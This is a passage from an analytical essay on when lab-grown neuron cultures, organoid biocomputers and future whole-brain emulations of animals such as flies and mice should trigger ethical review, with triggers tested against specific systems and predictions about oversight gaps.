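- Recurrent processing theory requires signals to loop back and forth between connected sensory areas. DishBrain had no cortical layers or complex areas for this.
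- Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, which seems far beyond a simple culture.
- Integrated information theory attributes some consciousness to any system that combines information. The amount, Φ, measures how far the parts affect one another as a whole.

They conclude that DishBrain could be conscious only under integrated information theory, because its Φ is above zero. However, they infer that Φ is above zero from the neurons' firing and responses to the game, without calculating it. Two unconnected cultures would also fire and respond without combining any information with each other.

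Birch objects more broadly that if any causally integrated system is conscious, then so is a kidney organoid, or at least some part of it. The theory also doesn't yet explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, so a reviewer who accepted Montoya and Montoya's conclusion still wouldn't know whether the culture was suffering.

*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a legal analysis, makes a related distinction between consciousness and sentience. An organoid might have sensory experiences that are neither good nor bad, probably before it could feel pain or pleasure. It would then be conscious but not sentient, and it is unclear whether the law should protect it.

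The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports a broad scientific consensus that current organoids and similar models aren't sentient, even in a rudimentary way. However, the legal analysis notes that, under several theories, even existing organoids could be conscious. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* calls sentience a "probable consequence" of an organoid's structure once it receives continued, patterned input. Biocomputing supplies such input, but the paper defines sentience as a biological capacity that makes conscious feeling possible, and doesn't claim that the organoid would feel anything. Hartung and colleagues report that some experts, by contrast, think organoids can never become conscious.

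The consensus seems right about the systems on sale, mainly because so many parts are missing. Unreviewed experiments have therefore probably harmed no culture so far. But researchers are adding the missing parts. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a 2025 model that joins cerebral tissue to midbrain and hindbrain tissue and to cells that line blood vessels. It still lacks a complete network of vessels and long-range connections. Jeziorski and colleagues expect work on better disease models to bring together the structures that support consciousness, "whether intentionally or not". Someone should be responsible for noticing when that happens, with triggers that define what to look for.

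### The triggers on offer

**Equivalent fetal age.** Koplin and Savulescu compare an organoid's development with a fetus's. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and the start of pain at about 30, but these are too uncertain to rule out 20. An organoid less developed than a 20-week fetal brain would therefore fall under the ordinary rules for stem cells and human tissue. Beyond that point, researchers would have to show that the expected benefits justified the possible harm and that they couldn't use non-sentient material instead. They would also have to use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the research required.

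Koplin and Savulescu add another tier for organoids that might develop advanced cognitive abilities, such as mature organoids that interact with their environment. Researchers would screen these organoids for such abilities and try to meet any resulting needs, perhaps even a need for company. Koplin and Savulescu call their use of fetal development coarse and would like better measures to replace it.

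**A working brainstem.** Birch calls a system a sentience candidate only if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Under his proposed "brainstem rule", an organoid of any size is a candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute that did the same job would also count.

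Birch says a moratorium or ban on that type of organoid may then be appropriate. Alternatively, each project could go through an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits, as animal experiments do. He and Heather Browning suggested in 2021 that animal research law could cover organoids. Ishida and colleagues, who include Kagan, also consider animal-style review more reasonable than a halt, but would exempt organoids with no plausible indicators of sentience. Kagan's support is notable because he works at Cortical Labs, whose first ethics paper argued against precaution.

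**Measured complexity.** *Organoids*, a systematic review of the ethics literature, finds that many researchers want a standard test for consciousness and often suggest the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. This is the hospital test that Cortical Labs likened to poking an ant nest. Doctors record the brain's response to a magnetic pulse as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. The score is

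PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

where *L* is the number of entries in the grid, *c* is the number of distinct patterns a compression program finds in it, and *H* is the entropy of the mix of ones and zeros. A response that stays in one place, or is the same everywhere, compresses well and scores low. One that spreads widely and differs from place to place scores high.

In *Beyond mimicry*, Niazi (2026) proposes a set of tests based on this idea that would apply to software, brain-inspired chips and living tissue. A complexity test is attractive for cultures because it does not depend on behaviour.

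**Graduated monitoring.** Complexity may rise gradually, so a single cut-off could be arbitrary. Monitoring in levels would add requirements in smaller steps. At the lowest level, a laboratory might only keep recordings. At a higher level, it would show them to an outsider, and at the highest, it would wait for permission to continue. Niazi wants ethical safeguards in the monitoring of organoid intelligence, and Koplin and Savulescu already add conditions tier by tier. As with China's guidelines, the main difficulty is deciding which readings should matter.

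The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that reviewers consider three factors together. The first is the model's features, such as complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal. The second is the model's environment and the researchers' methods, including any connection to a computer that lets the model interact with the outside world. The third is the project's aims, such as reproducing responses to pain. The council offers these factors as a starting point for discussion and doesn't say whether one alone would be enough to trigger extra review.

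### Running the triggers on three systems

The next table applies these triggers to a DishBrain culture playing Pong, the rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore, and an organoid that a customer uses over the internet through the Neuroplatform.

| Trigger | DishBrain culture | CL1 rack | Neuroplatform organoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to a 20-week fetal brain | No by structure, perhaps by cell maturity | No by structure, perhaps by cell maturity | Probably not, though it can be more than 20 weeks old |
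| Working brainstem or substitute | No | No | No |
| Measured complexity | Probably low, but no agreed cut-off | No agreed cut-off, and unclear what to measure | No agreed cut-off, and only eight electrodes |
| Graduated monitoring | Lowest level | Lowest level, until the cultures become more complex | Lowest level |
| Nuffield: features | No | No | No |
| Nuffield: environment and methods | Yes | Yes, if it runs a closed loop | Depends on the experiment |
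| Nuffield: aims | Unclear | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |

Fetal age is a poor trigger for reviewing DishBrain. Milford and colleagues report that cortical neurons grown for two and a half months can resemble those of a fetus 19 to 24 weeks after conception. Most of DishBrain's human cultures were ready to play after about 80 days. If they matured at the same pace, the individual cells may have reached the 20-week mark even though the flat layer did not resemble any fetal brain. Koplin and Savulescu compare the form of the whole organoid with that of a fetal brain, so the culture would be exempt for as long as it stayed flat, however well it learned to play. Their tier for interaction with the environment probably wouldn't cover it either, because they intend it for mature organoids.

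The brainstem rule also exempts all three systems. Birch presents it as one way to become a sentience candidate and says there may be others, so failing the test doesn't prove that a system is harmless, though a company might be tempted to treat it as proof.

For biocomputing, the most useful part of the rule may be its clause on artificial substitutes. Software already controls when these cultures receive pulses and when they rest, but a schedule of pulses is not a substitute for a brainstem. However, an engineer might find that cultures learn better under a controller that senses their activity and switches them between active and quiet states, similar to waking and sleep. Such a controller might satisfy the rule without adding any cells, and a review that looked only at tissue would miss it.

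Complexity scores are hard to use on neuron cultures. The chips record from between eight and about a thousand electrodes, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable. Doctors could check the index against people who were clearly awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, but nobody can do that with a culture. Milford and colleagues expect DishBrain to have too few neurons for a high score, and add that even human infants score differently from adults.

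A rule based on size or complexity would also need to define what counts as one system when machines are linked. Twenty full CL1s in a rack hold 16 million neurons, more than the 10 million that the Johns Hopkins team wants in a single organoid. But neurons in separate boxes can influence one another only through software, if at all, so adding them up would make the rack look far more brain-like than it is. Counting each box separately might miss something if engineers linked the boxes closely enough, and Cortical Labs has already connected 15 machines.

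The Nuffield factor on environment and methods is the only trigger that clearly covers DishBrain. The culture received information about a simulated world and changed that world through its firing. A CL1 running the Doom system would count for the same reason, whatever its anatomy. The answer varies among Neuroplatform experiments, but a closed-loop experiment that rewards firing with dopamine would probably count. The Braille organoids are harder to classify because they received information from a robot's touch sensor, but their responses changed nothing outside the dish.

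The aims factor gives less guidance. The council's two examples are cognitive enhancement and models of pain, and playing Pong is neither. Kagan's search for a "Minimal Viable Brain" seems closer to the underlying worry, because success would produce a culture that processes information more flexibly. The council's examples don't settle whether that is close enough.

### False alarms and missed cases

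Rules based on anatomy don't cover DishBrain because they apply to tissue that closely resembles a brain, and a flat layer of neurons hardly resembles one. A closed-loop rule does cover it because the rule is based on what the tissue is doing. But that rule also covers many harmless experiments. For example, the Twente group sent pulses to cultures of rat neurons until they responded, which is a closed loop, and a drug test on neurons that play a game is one too.

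A closed-loop rule would also miss some of the more worrying work. The four-part assembloid that models the route of pain signals played no game and controlled no robot. It also had no brainstem, so the brainstem rule would miss it. The aims factor would probably catch it, or at least a later project that used such tissue to test painkillers. Jeziorski and colleagues expect that researchers may deliberately create states in organoids that resemble those of a human brain in pain, because testing a painkiller requires a pain-like state for the drug to relieve. No single trigger covers both this work and a flat culture that plays Doom.

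Using several triggers produces more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that two out of 1,000 projects deserve serious concern, and a broad set of triggers flags both, along with a fifth of the other 998. Reviewers then receive about 202 projects, 99% of which are false alarms. If each review takes an hour, that is about five weeks' work for one person. If each takes 40 hours of a committee's time, the total is more than 8,000 hours, and researchers would reasonably question the delay.

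A broad trigger should therefore impose only a small burden. Any closed loop with human neurons could require a short form, and only features such as brainstem-like control or an attempt to reproduce pain would send the project to a committee that could refuse it. This fits the precautionary reasoning in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, which explains that acting on limited evidence is sensible when the possible outcome is very serious. Limited evidence justifies spending an hour reading a form, but a ban needs considerably more evidence.

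The committee would then have to decide what counts as protection. Browning and Veit (2023), in *The welfare of brain organoids*, find very little guidance on this. Reviewers can ask for pain relief or better housing for an animal. For a more advanced version of DishBrain, they might ask for shorter bursts of random pulses after a miss, but nobody knows whether the culture would find those worse than no stimulation.

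This ignorance is also a problem for Birch's definition, which requires enough evidence to identify risks and design precautions. A very unfamiliar system could have a realistic chance of feeling something and still not qualify, because nobody knows what would harm it. This is more likely to happen with cultures on chips than with animals. A committee could reduce the problem by asking for research on what might harm the tissue before approving more complex versions.

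### Who would have to report

In a university laboratory, the same team usually knows what the tissue is like and what the experiment does. Under the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' proposed project log, researchers would also update their entry when plans change, for instance after an unexpected finding. That would have suited DishBrain, and it would suit the Johns Hopkins programme well if American universities adopted something similar.

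Review based on a model's features and an experiment's aims and methods doesn't work as well for rented neurons, because this information is split between the company, which knows the tissue, and the customer, who knows the experiment. The company would have to report the model's features itself and collect the aims and methods from each customer, including people who rent neurons from home.

Some triggers are also much easier to check than others. An auditor with a CL1's saved recordings and the customer's code could establish whether the stimulation had depended on the neurons' activity. It would be far harder to establish whether a company had overlooked an indicator of sentience. Ishida and colleagues' proposal depends on that judgement, because it would exempt cultures with no plausible indicators from special review. If nobody is required to look for indicators, a company could qualify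 for the exemption by not looking for them.

The accuracy of self-reporting will also depend on how much it delays customers' work. If ticking "closed loop" on a form led to an hour's delay, most customers would probably tick it. If it stopped their work for three months while they paid rent on a culture that lives for six, some would describe the experiment as something else to avoid the delay.

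## What the record predicts for review of brain emulations

Nobody has built a whole-brain emulation of a mammal, but in 2026 a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and hobbyists ran a fly's wiring in video games. We can use those events as a small check on predictions about future review based on the record of neuron cultures.

### From a fly's wiring to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory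 if the writer had it and lack it if the writer didn't.

Wiring maps have advanced further than the other things researchers need to build an emulation. On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain call this map, which anyone can download, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

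A wiring map does nothing until someone adds rules for how the neurons behave. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault explains how Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 with an earlier fly map. In simplified form, each neuron follows

τ · dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢ + w · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t)

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i* above its resting level, sⱼ(t) represents the spikes arriving from neuron *j*, and Aᵢⱼ is the number of connections from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits its neighbours. The voltage leaks away at a rate set by τ, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same τ and threshold, and one constant, *w*, sets the strength of every connection. Shiu and colleagues found *w* by trial and error.

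This crude model reproduced some simple behaviours, which suggests that wiring matters a great deal in flies. But the map doesn't show how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or how individual neurons differ. Recordings of a living brain's activity could fill some of those gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

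In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg calls the result "a real uploaded animal" and gives its behavioural accuracy as 91%, but doesn't explain how the company measured that. He acknowledges that the model can't form long-term memories, and that the company had no scan of the fly's body and so had to choose which brain signals would control which movements.

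*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a reply from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the simulated body produced most of the fly's behavior. Walking and grooming were ready-made routines that the brain model only switched on and off. The glowing neurons in the company's video came from a different model. Even a random number generator connected to such a body could produce something that looked like a fly. The criticism seems right, so the video is poor evidence of emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it.

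The September map prompted many amateur projects. A graduate student at Georgia Tech, helped by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a fly flying in Minecraft two days after the map came out, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers also made the map run Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault looked for the code behind such projects and found that most didn't connect the fly's senses to its movements in a full loop. For instance, the fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

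Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very ambitious. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Finishing the imaging in two years would take 50 such microscopes. Correcting the traced wiring by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. AI could greatly reduce the cost of correction, and Google says its latest methods already trace neurons faster and more accurately.

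Google plans next to map the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and part of a mouse brain. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful emulation as increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, perhaps within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. The predictions below will therefore probably be tested on emulations of fish before emulations of mice.

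### Treating the model as the animal

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who used to build computer models of neural networks, made the best-known case for precaution. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, under which emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica, *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*).

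A brain emulation is meant to reproduce the internal causes at work in an animal's brain, so if those causes produce pain in a mouse, they might also produce it in the software. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". Precautions could be simple, because a programmer could give an emulated mouse a perfect virtual painkiller or leave out its pain system.

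Leaving out pain would defeat the purpose of some experiments, though. A company that wants to test painkillers on an emulated mouse needs the mouse's pain system, just as it would need one in an organoid. Taking the precaution would mean giving up the test, so someone has to decide whether it is worth running.

Some philosophers reject the argument's starting premise. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular chemistry and hardware of neurons. If so, a model that copied only the wiring would feel nothing, however convincing its behaviour. Sandberg doesn't need to refute this, because his principle requires only a realistic chance that structure is enough for consciousness. But someone who thinks that chance is tiny will see little reason to spend money on following the principle.

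Sandberg also says that if the electrical activity inside a model looked nothing like the animal's, that would be evidence against suffering, and the model would not be close enough to the animal to cause concern. Current fly models probably don't raise this concern, since nobody has shown that their internal activity matches a living fly's. Sandberg's principle would also give an accurate fly model little protection, because the principle copies the rules for real animals, and even strict laboratories place few restrictions on work with invertebrates.

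Later writers have mostly extended the comparison with animals. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) presents insect emulations as a chance to write ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a person. In *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018), Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine methods to reduce suffering. An essay published by The Next Web (2019) calls for scrutiny like that given to animal research and to research on human neural tissue. Animal research is the better model because scrutiny of human neural tissue can be limited to where the cells came from, as DishBrain and the Neuroplatform show.

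Chomanski thinks protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on individual kindness. He borrows a definition under which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can supply, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulation would need computing power and a tolerable virtual world, and whoever controlled the computer could withhold both. It would be less vulnerable if several independent parties had the power to help it, or if the controller had less discretion. Chomanski therefore favours several competing protective institutions over one central authority.

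### Five predictions

The cases in this field suggest how institutions will handle the first whole-brain models of a fish or a mouse. Some of the evidence from flies was already public in 2026, so agreement with it can't count as a successful prediction.

How much review a brain emulation receives will depend on the biological material used to make it, not on what the emulation can do. DishBrain's mouse and human cultures played the same game, but the team reported committee approval only for the mouse work. An emulation of a mouse brain built from newly killed mice is likely to receive more review than an identical one built from a downloaded brain map. The prediction would be false if regulators or institutions treated those two emulations alike, or if they reviewed an emulation because of what it could do when the project used no animals or tissue.

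Committees will review the scanning of an animal's brain, but nobody will be required to review the running of the model. The committee that approved DishBrain's mouse work had no evident reason to consider what happened to the neurons afterwards. This prediction fails if the ethics statement in the paper introducing the first whole-brain fish or mouse model names a committee whose approval the team needed before running it.

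The third prediction is that review will weaken when a model becomes a product or a remote service, as it did when CL1 buyers and Neuroplatform users began to bring their own experiments. The prediction fails if the first company to sell or host such a model requires every customer to show approval from an outside committee.

Ethics work on brain emulations will be voluntary and advisory, as it was in the Johns Hopkins programme. Emulation seems to be starting that way. Andregg promises to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box", but he doesn't say who will check. He thanks Sandberg as one of the company's advisers without describing his role. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics out of their report, which is reasonable for a technical survey but gives funders who rely on it no guidance on ethics. The prediction would be wrong if the first team to emulate a mouse gave an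 outside body the power to stop a run. An exception is most likely to come from a public funder, because the US National Science Foundation has already made ethics research a condition of organoid grants.

Finally, a disputed claim of sentience will draw commentary before it draws rules. The DishBrain paper's title led to blog posts and an exchange of letters, and years later British experts still thought it was too early to legislate. The dispute over Eon's fly began similarly. The Carboncopies Foundation compares it with what it calls the "Sentient Pong" debacle and asks for clearer definitions and tests of accuracy, but not for rules about the fly's welfare. This prediction will be wrong if a legislature, regulator or major funder adopts a binding rule on emulations within a year of the first prominent claim that a fish or mouse model can feel.

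### One mouse, from tissue to download

Suppose a university team in England wants to emulate a mouse to test painkillers. It records the mouse's brain activity while the animal explores a cage and while it feels mild pain. The team then kills the mouse, maps its brain, builds a model and puts it online. Under current rules, the review would probably look like this.

| Step | What the team does | Review to expect |
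|---|---|---|
| Living mouse | Operates on the mouse and records its neurons | Required: a local animal welfare and ethics body, and Home Office licences |
| Tissue | Kills the mouse, then preserves and slices its brain | Required for the mouse; ordinary safety rules for the tissue |
| Scan | Images the slices and traces the wiring | None for welfare; the funder may check plans for the data |
| Model | Fits the neurons' behaviour to the recordings | None required; an ethicist may advise |
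| First run | Connects the model to a virtual body and gives it pain signals | None required |
| Public release | Publishes a paper and puts the map and code online | The journal may ask about the living mouse |
| Use by strangers | Nothing; other people run and change the model | None, apart from the licence terms |

The mouse is well protected while it lives. Bostrom notes that every application for a British project licence must assess harms and benefits. The committee could ask for better anaesthetic, fewer recordings or fewer mice.

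Its authority ends when the tissue becomes data. This does no harm at first, because a stack of images can't feel anything. The gap matters when the team first runs a model designed to react as the mouse did and sends pain signals into it. If the model can suffer at all, its suffering could begin with that run, which nobody has to approve.

Existing review could even push painful experiments from animals onto emulations. A committee that applies the three Rs will ask whether software could replace some of the animals, and Sandberg told Ars Technica that one purpose of emulation is to avoid the ethical problems of animal research. This is a great improvement if the emulation feels nothing, but if it feels what the mouse felt, the committee has moved the suffering into a system it has no power to review.

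The release would be hard to reverse, because the team couldn't recall the files once other people had copied them, and its licence terms would be about as effective as those on any other popular download. The fly map took ten years and 44 person-years of manual checking to make, according to 新智元, and a student then put it in a game in two days. A mouse model would need much more computing power, which would slow hobbyists down for a while.

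The details would differ in another country. A company with private money might avoid a funder's questions, and a team that started from someone else's published map would skip the first three rows. That team could then build, run and release a mouse emulation without needing anyone's ethical approval.

### Where the comparison could fail

These predictions may be too optimistic because software differs from a dish of neurons. A CL1 culture dies within six months, and the customer has to go back to a supplier for more cells, whereas a file doesn't wear out. Users can also copy, pause, delete and restore a file, so even a careful reviewer would struggle to say how many animals an experiment used. For example, a laboratory that runs one emulated mouse a thousand times from the same saved state could be said to have used one mouse or a thousand.

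A committee might limit a painful test to one hour, but an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would go through nearly 42 days in that hour, so the limit would have to count time inside the emulation. Death is also harder to assess. Sandberg points out that an emulation restored from a backup loses only what has happened since the backup, which seems less bad than dying, but nobody knows how a review committee should weigh that loss.

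Other differences could make review better. An emulated mouse has a body, a recognisable species and familiar behaviour, while a culture has only spikes. People already felt sorry for the simulated fly. One commenter on the Minecraft video imagined being a simulated fly that can't smell, and Mineault mentions a Reddit user who worried that people were torturing the fly. If an emulated mouse squeals when someone pinches its tail, the public may demand rules much sooner than it did for DishBrain.

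But that sympathy could be misdirected. Mineault flatly denies that the virtual fly brains are conscious, and the Carboncopies Foundation's criticism shows how much of their appeal can come from animation. A crude model with a convincing body might be protected while an accurate model without a body, which needs protection more, is not.

Reviewers could also examine an emulation far more closely than a culture. The computer can save the state of every simulated neuron at every moment, and the team can compare those states with recordings from the original animal. A committee could then check whether Sandberg's exception for models with the wrong electrical activity applies. Researchers still need to agree on the test, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations.

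A human emulation would be different again because scanning would probably destroy the person's brain. Sandberg compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, and no hospital could treat that as routine work on an existing cell line. The person's death would prompt scrutiny, but that wouldn't guarantee any review of what happened to the copy afterwards.

The cases behind the predictions are also few, recent and closely related. The four main ones contain no record that anyone needed outside approval for what they did with the neurons on a chip. If the four were independent, a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of the same result next time at 5/6, or 83%. The rule's formula is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where *n* is the number of cases and *k* the number that went this way. But the same people appear across the cases. Brett Kagan helped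 build DishBrain and the CL1, signed the organoid intelligence declaration and helped write recommendations on regulation. If the four cases are worth only two independent ones, the estimate falls to 75%. The rule also assumes that the next case is of the same kind, which a critic would dispute.

Such a critic could say that light review of simple systems is very weak evidence of how society would treat a convincing emulation. Committees had good reason to think that DishBrain felt nothing, so even if they approved it with little scrutiny, they might not do the same for an emulated mouse that flinches. Other cases in the record support this view. Britain recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient after a review of the scientific evidence, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research tightened its rules on embryo models as they became more realistic.

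This is a good reason to doubt any prediction that people won't care, but a weaker objection to the predictions about who has the authority to act. A lenient committee can become strict as the evidence changes, but the mouse in the example would have no committee after the scan. Somebody would have to give one the authority, and the essay in The Next Web argues that protections for animals and human subjects came only after serious ethical failures. The fifth prediction, about commentary and rules, is the least certain because a vivid enough demonstration might produce a law within months, although the model could have spread widely by then.

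### Remedies and their costs

A staged scheme could deal with each predicted failure, but none of the remedies is free.

| Predicted failure | What the scheme would need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review follows biological material | A trigger based on the model, such as any whole-brain model of a vertebrate or cephalopod in a closed loop | Disputes over crude models, and forms for many that feel nothing |
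| Nobody reviews the running of the model | Approval of planned runs before the first one | Delay, new expertise and less incentive to replace real animals |
| Review thins out after release | A check before the map and model go public, with hosted access for the most worrying models | Slower and less open science |
| Advisers can't stop anything | A right to refer a run to an outside committee, which can pause it | Money, time and perhaps less candour from researchers |
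| Rules come after the argument | An agreement in advance on which findings lead to which restrictions | Rules that may rest on a mistaken theory |

If an emulated mouse required as much paperwork as a real one, laboratories would have less reason to stop using real mice, which almost certainly suffer more than today's software. A short form would be enough for models that lack a working pain system or whose activity is clearly unlike the animal's. The full committee would review only accurate models that someone planned to hurt or release.

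Under hosted access, users run experiments on the builder's computers and never receive the file, so the builder can refuse a request or stop a run. But scientists would lose the freedom to inspect and improve the model, a freedom that has made the fly maps so useful. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open development because it appears to make emulation safer if the computers running the models are secure, though they think openness may be more dangerous if those computers are deeply insecure. A single host would also have the sort of unchecked power over an emulation that worries Chomanski. Several hosts, each answering to an outside committee, would reduce that power but cost more to run.

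Agreements made in advance need an expiry date. A funder might decide now that a fish model with realistic responses to injury needs outside review, and learn in five years that those responses are only reflexes. Without a date for reconsidering the rule, anyone who found it inconvenient or wanted it stricter would have to campaign to change it.

Cost is the smallest obstacle to review at the mapping stage. Even $10 million spent on review would add less than 0.2% to the lowest Wellcome estimate for mapping a mouse brain. The field is also small enough for a few shared committees to cover. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which would make fewer than 50 teams of ten.

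Review would be much more burdensome after release, when a student's weekend project might require the same form as the work of a laboratory with a billion-dollar budget. A staged scheme should therefore review the builders most strictly, before they publish a brain map and model accurate enough to raise concern. Funders could make this review a condition of the original grant, while they can still withhold money.
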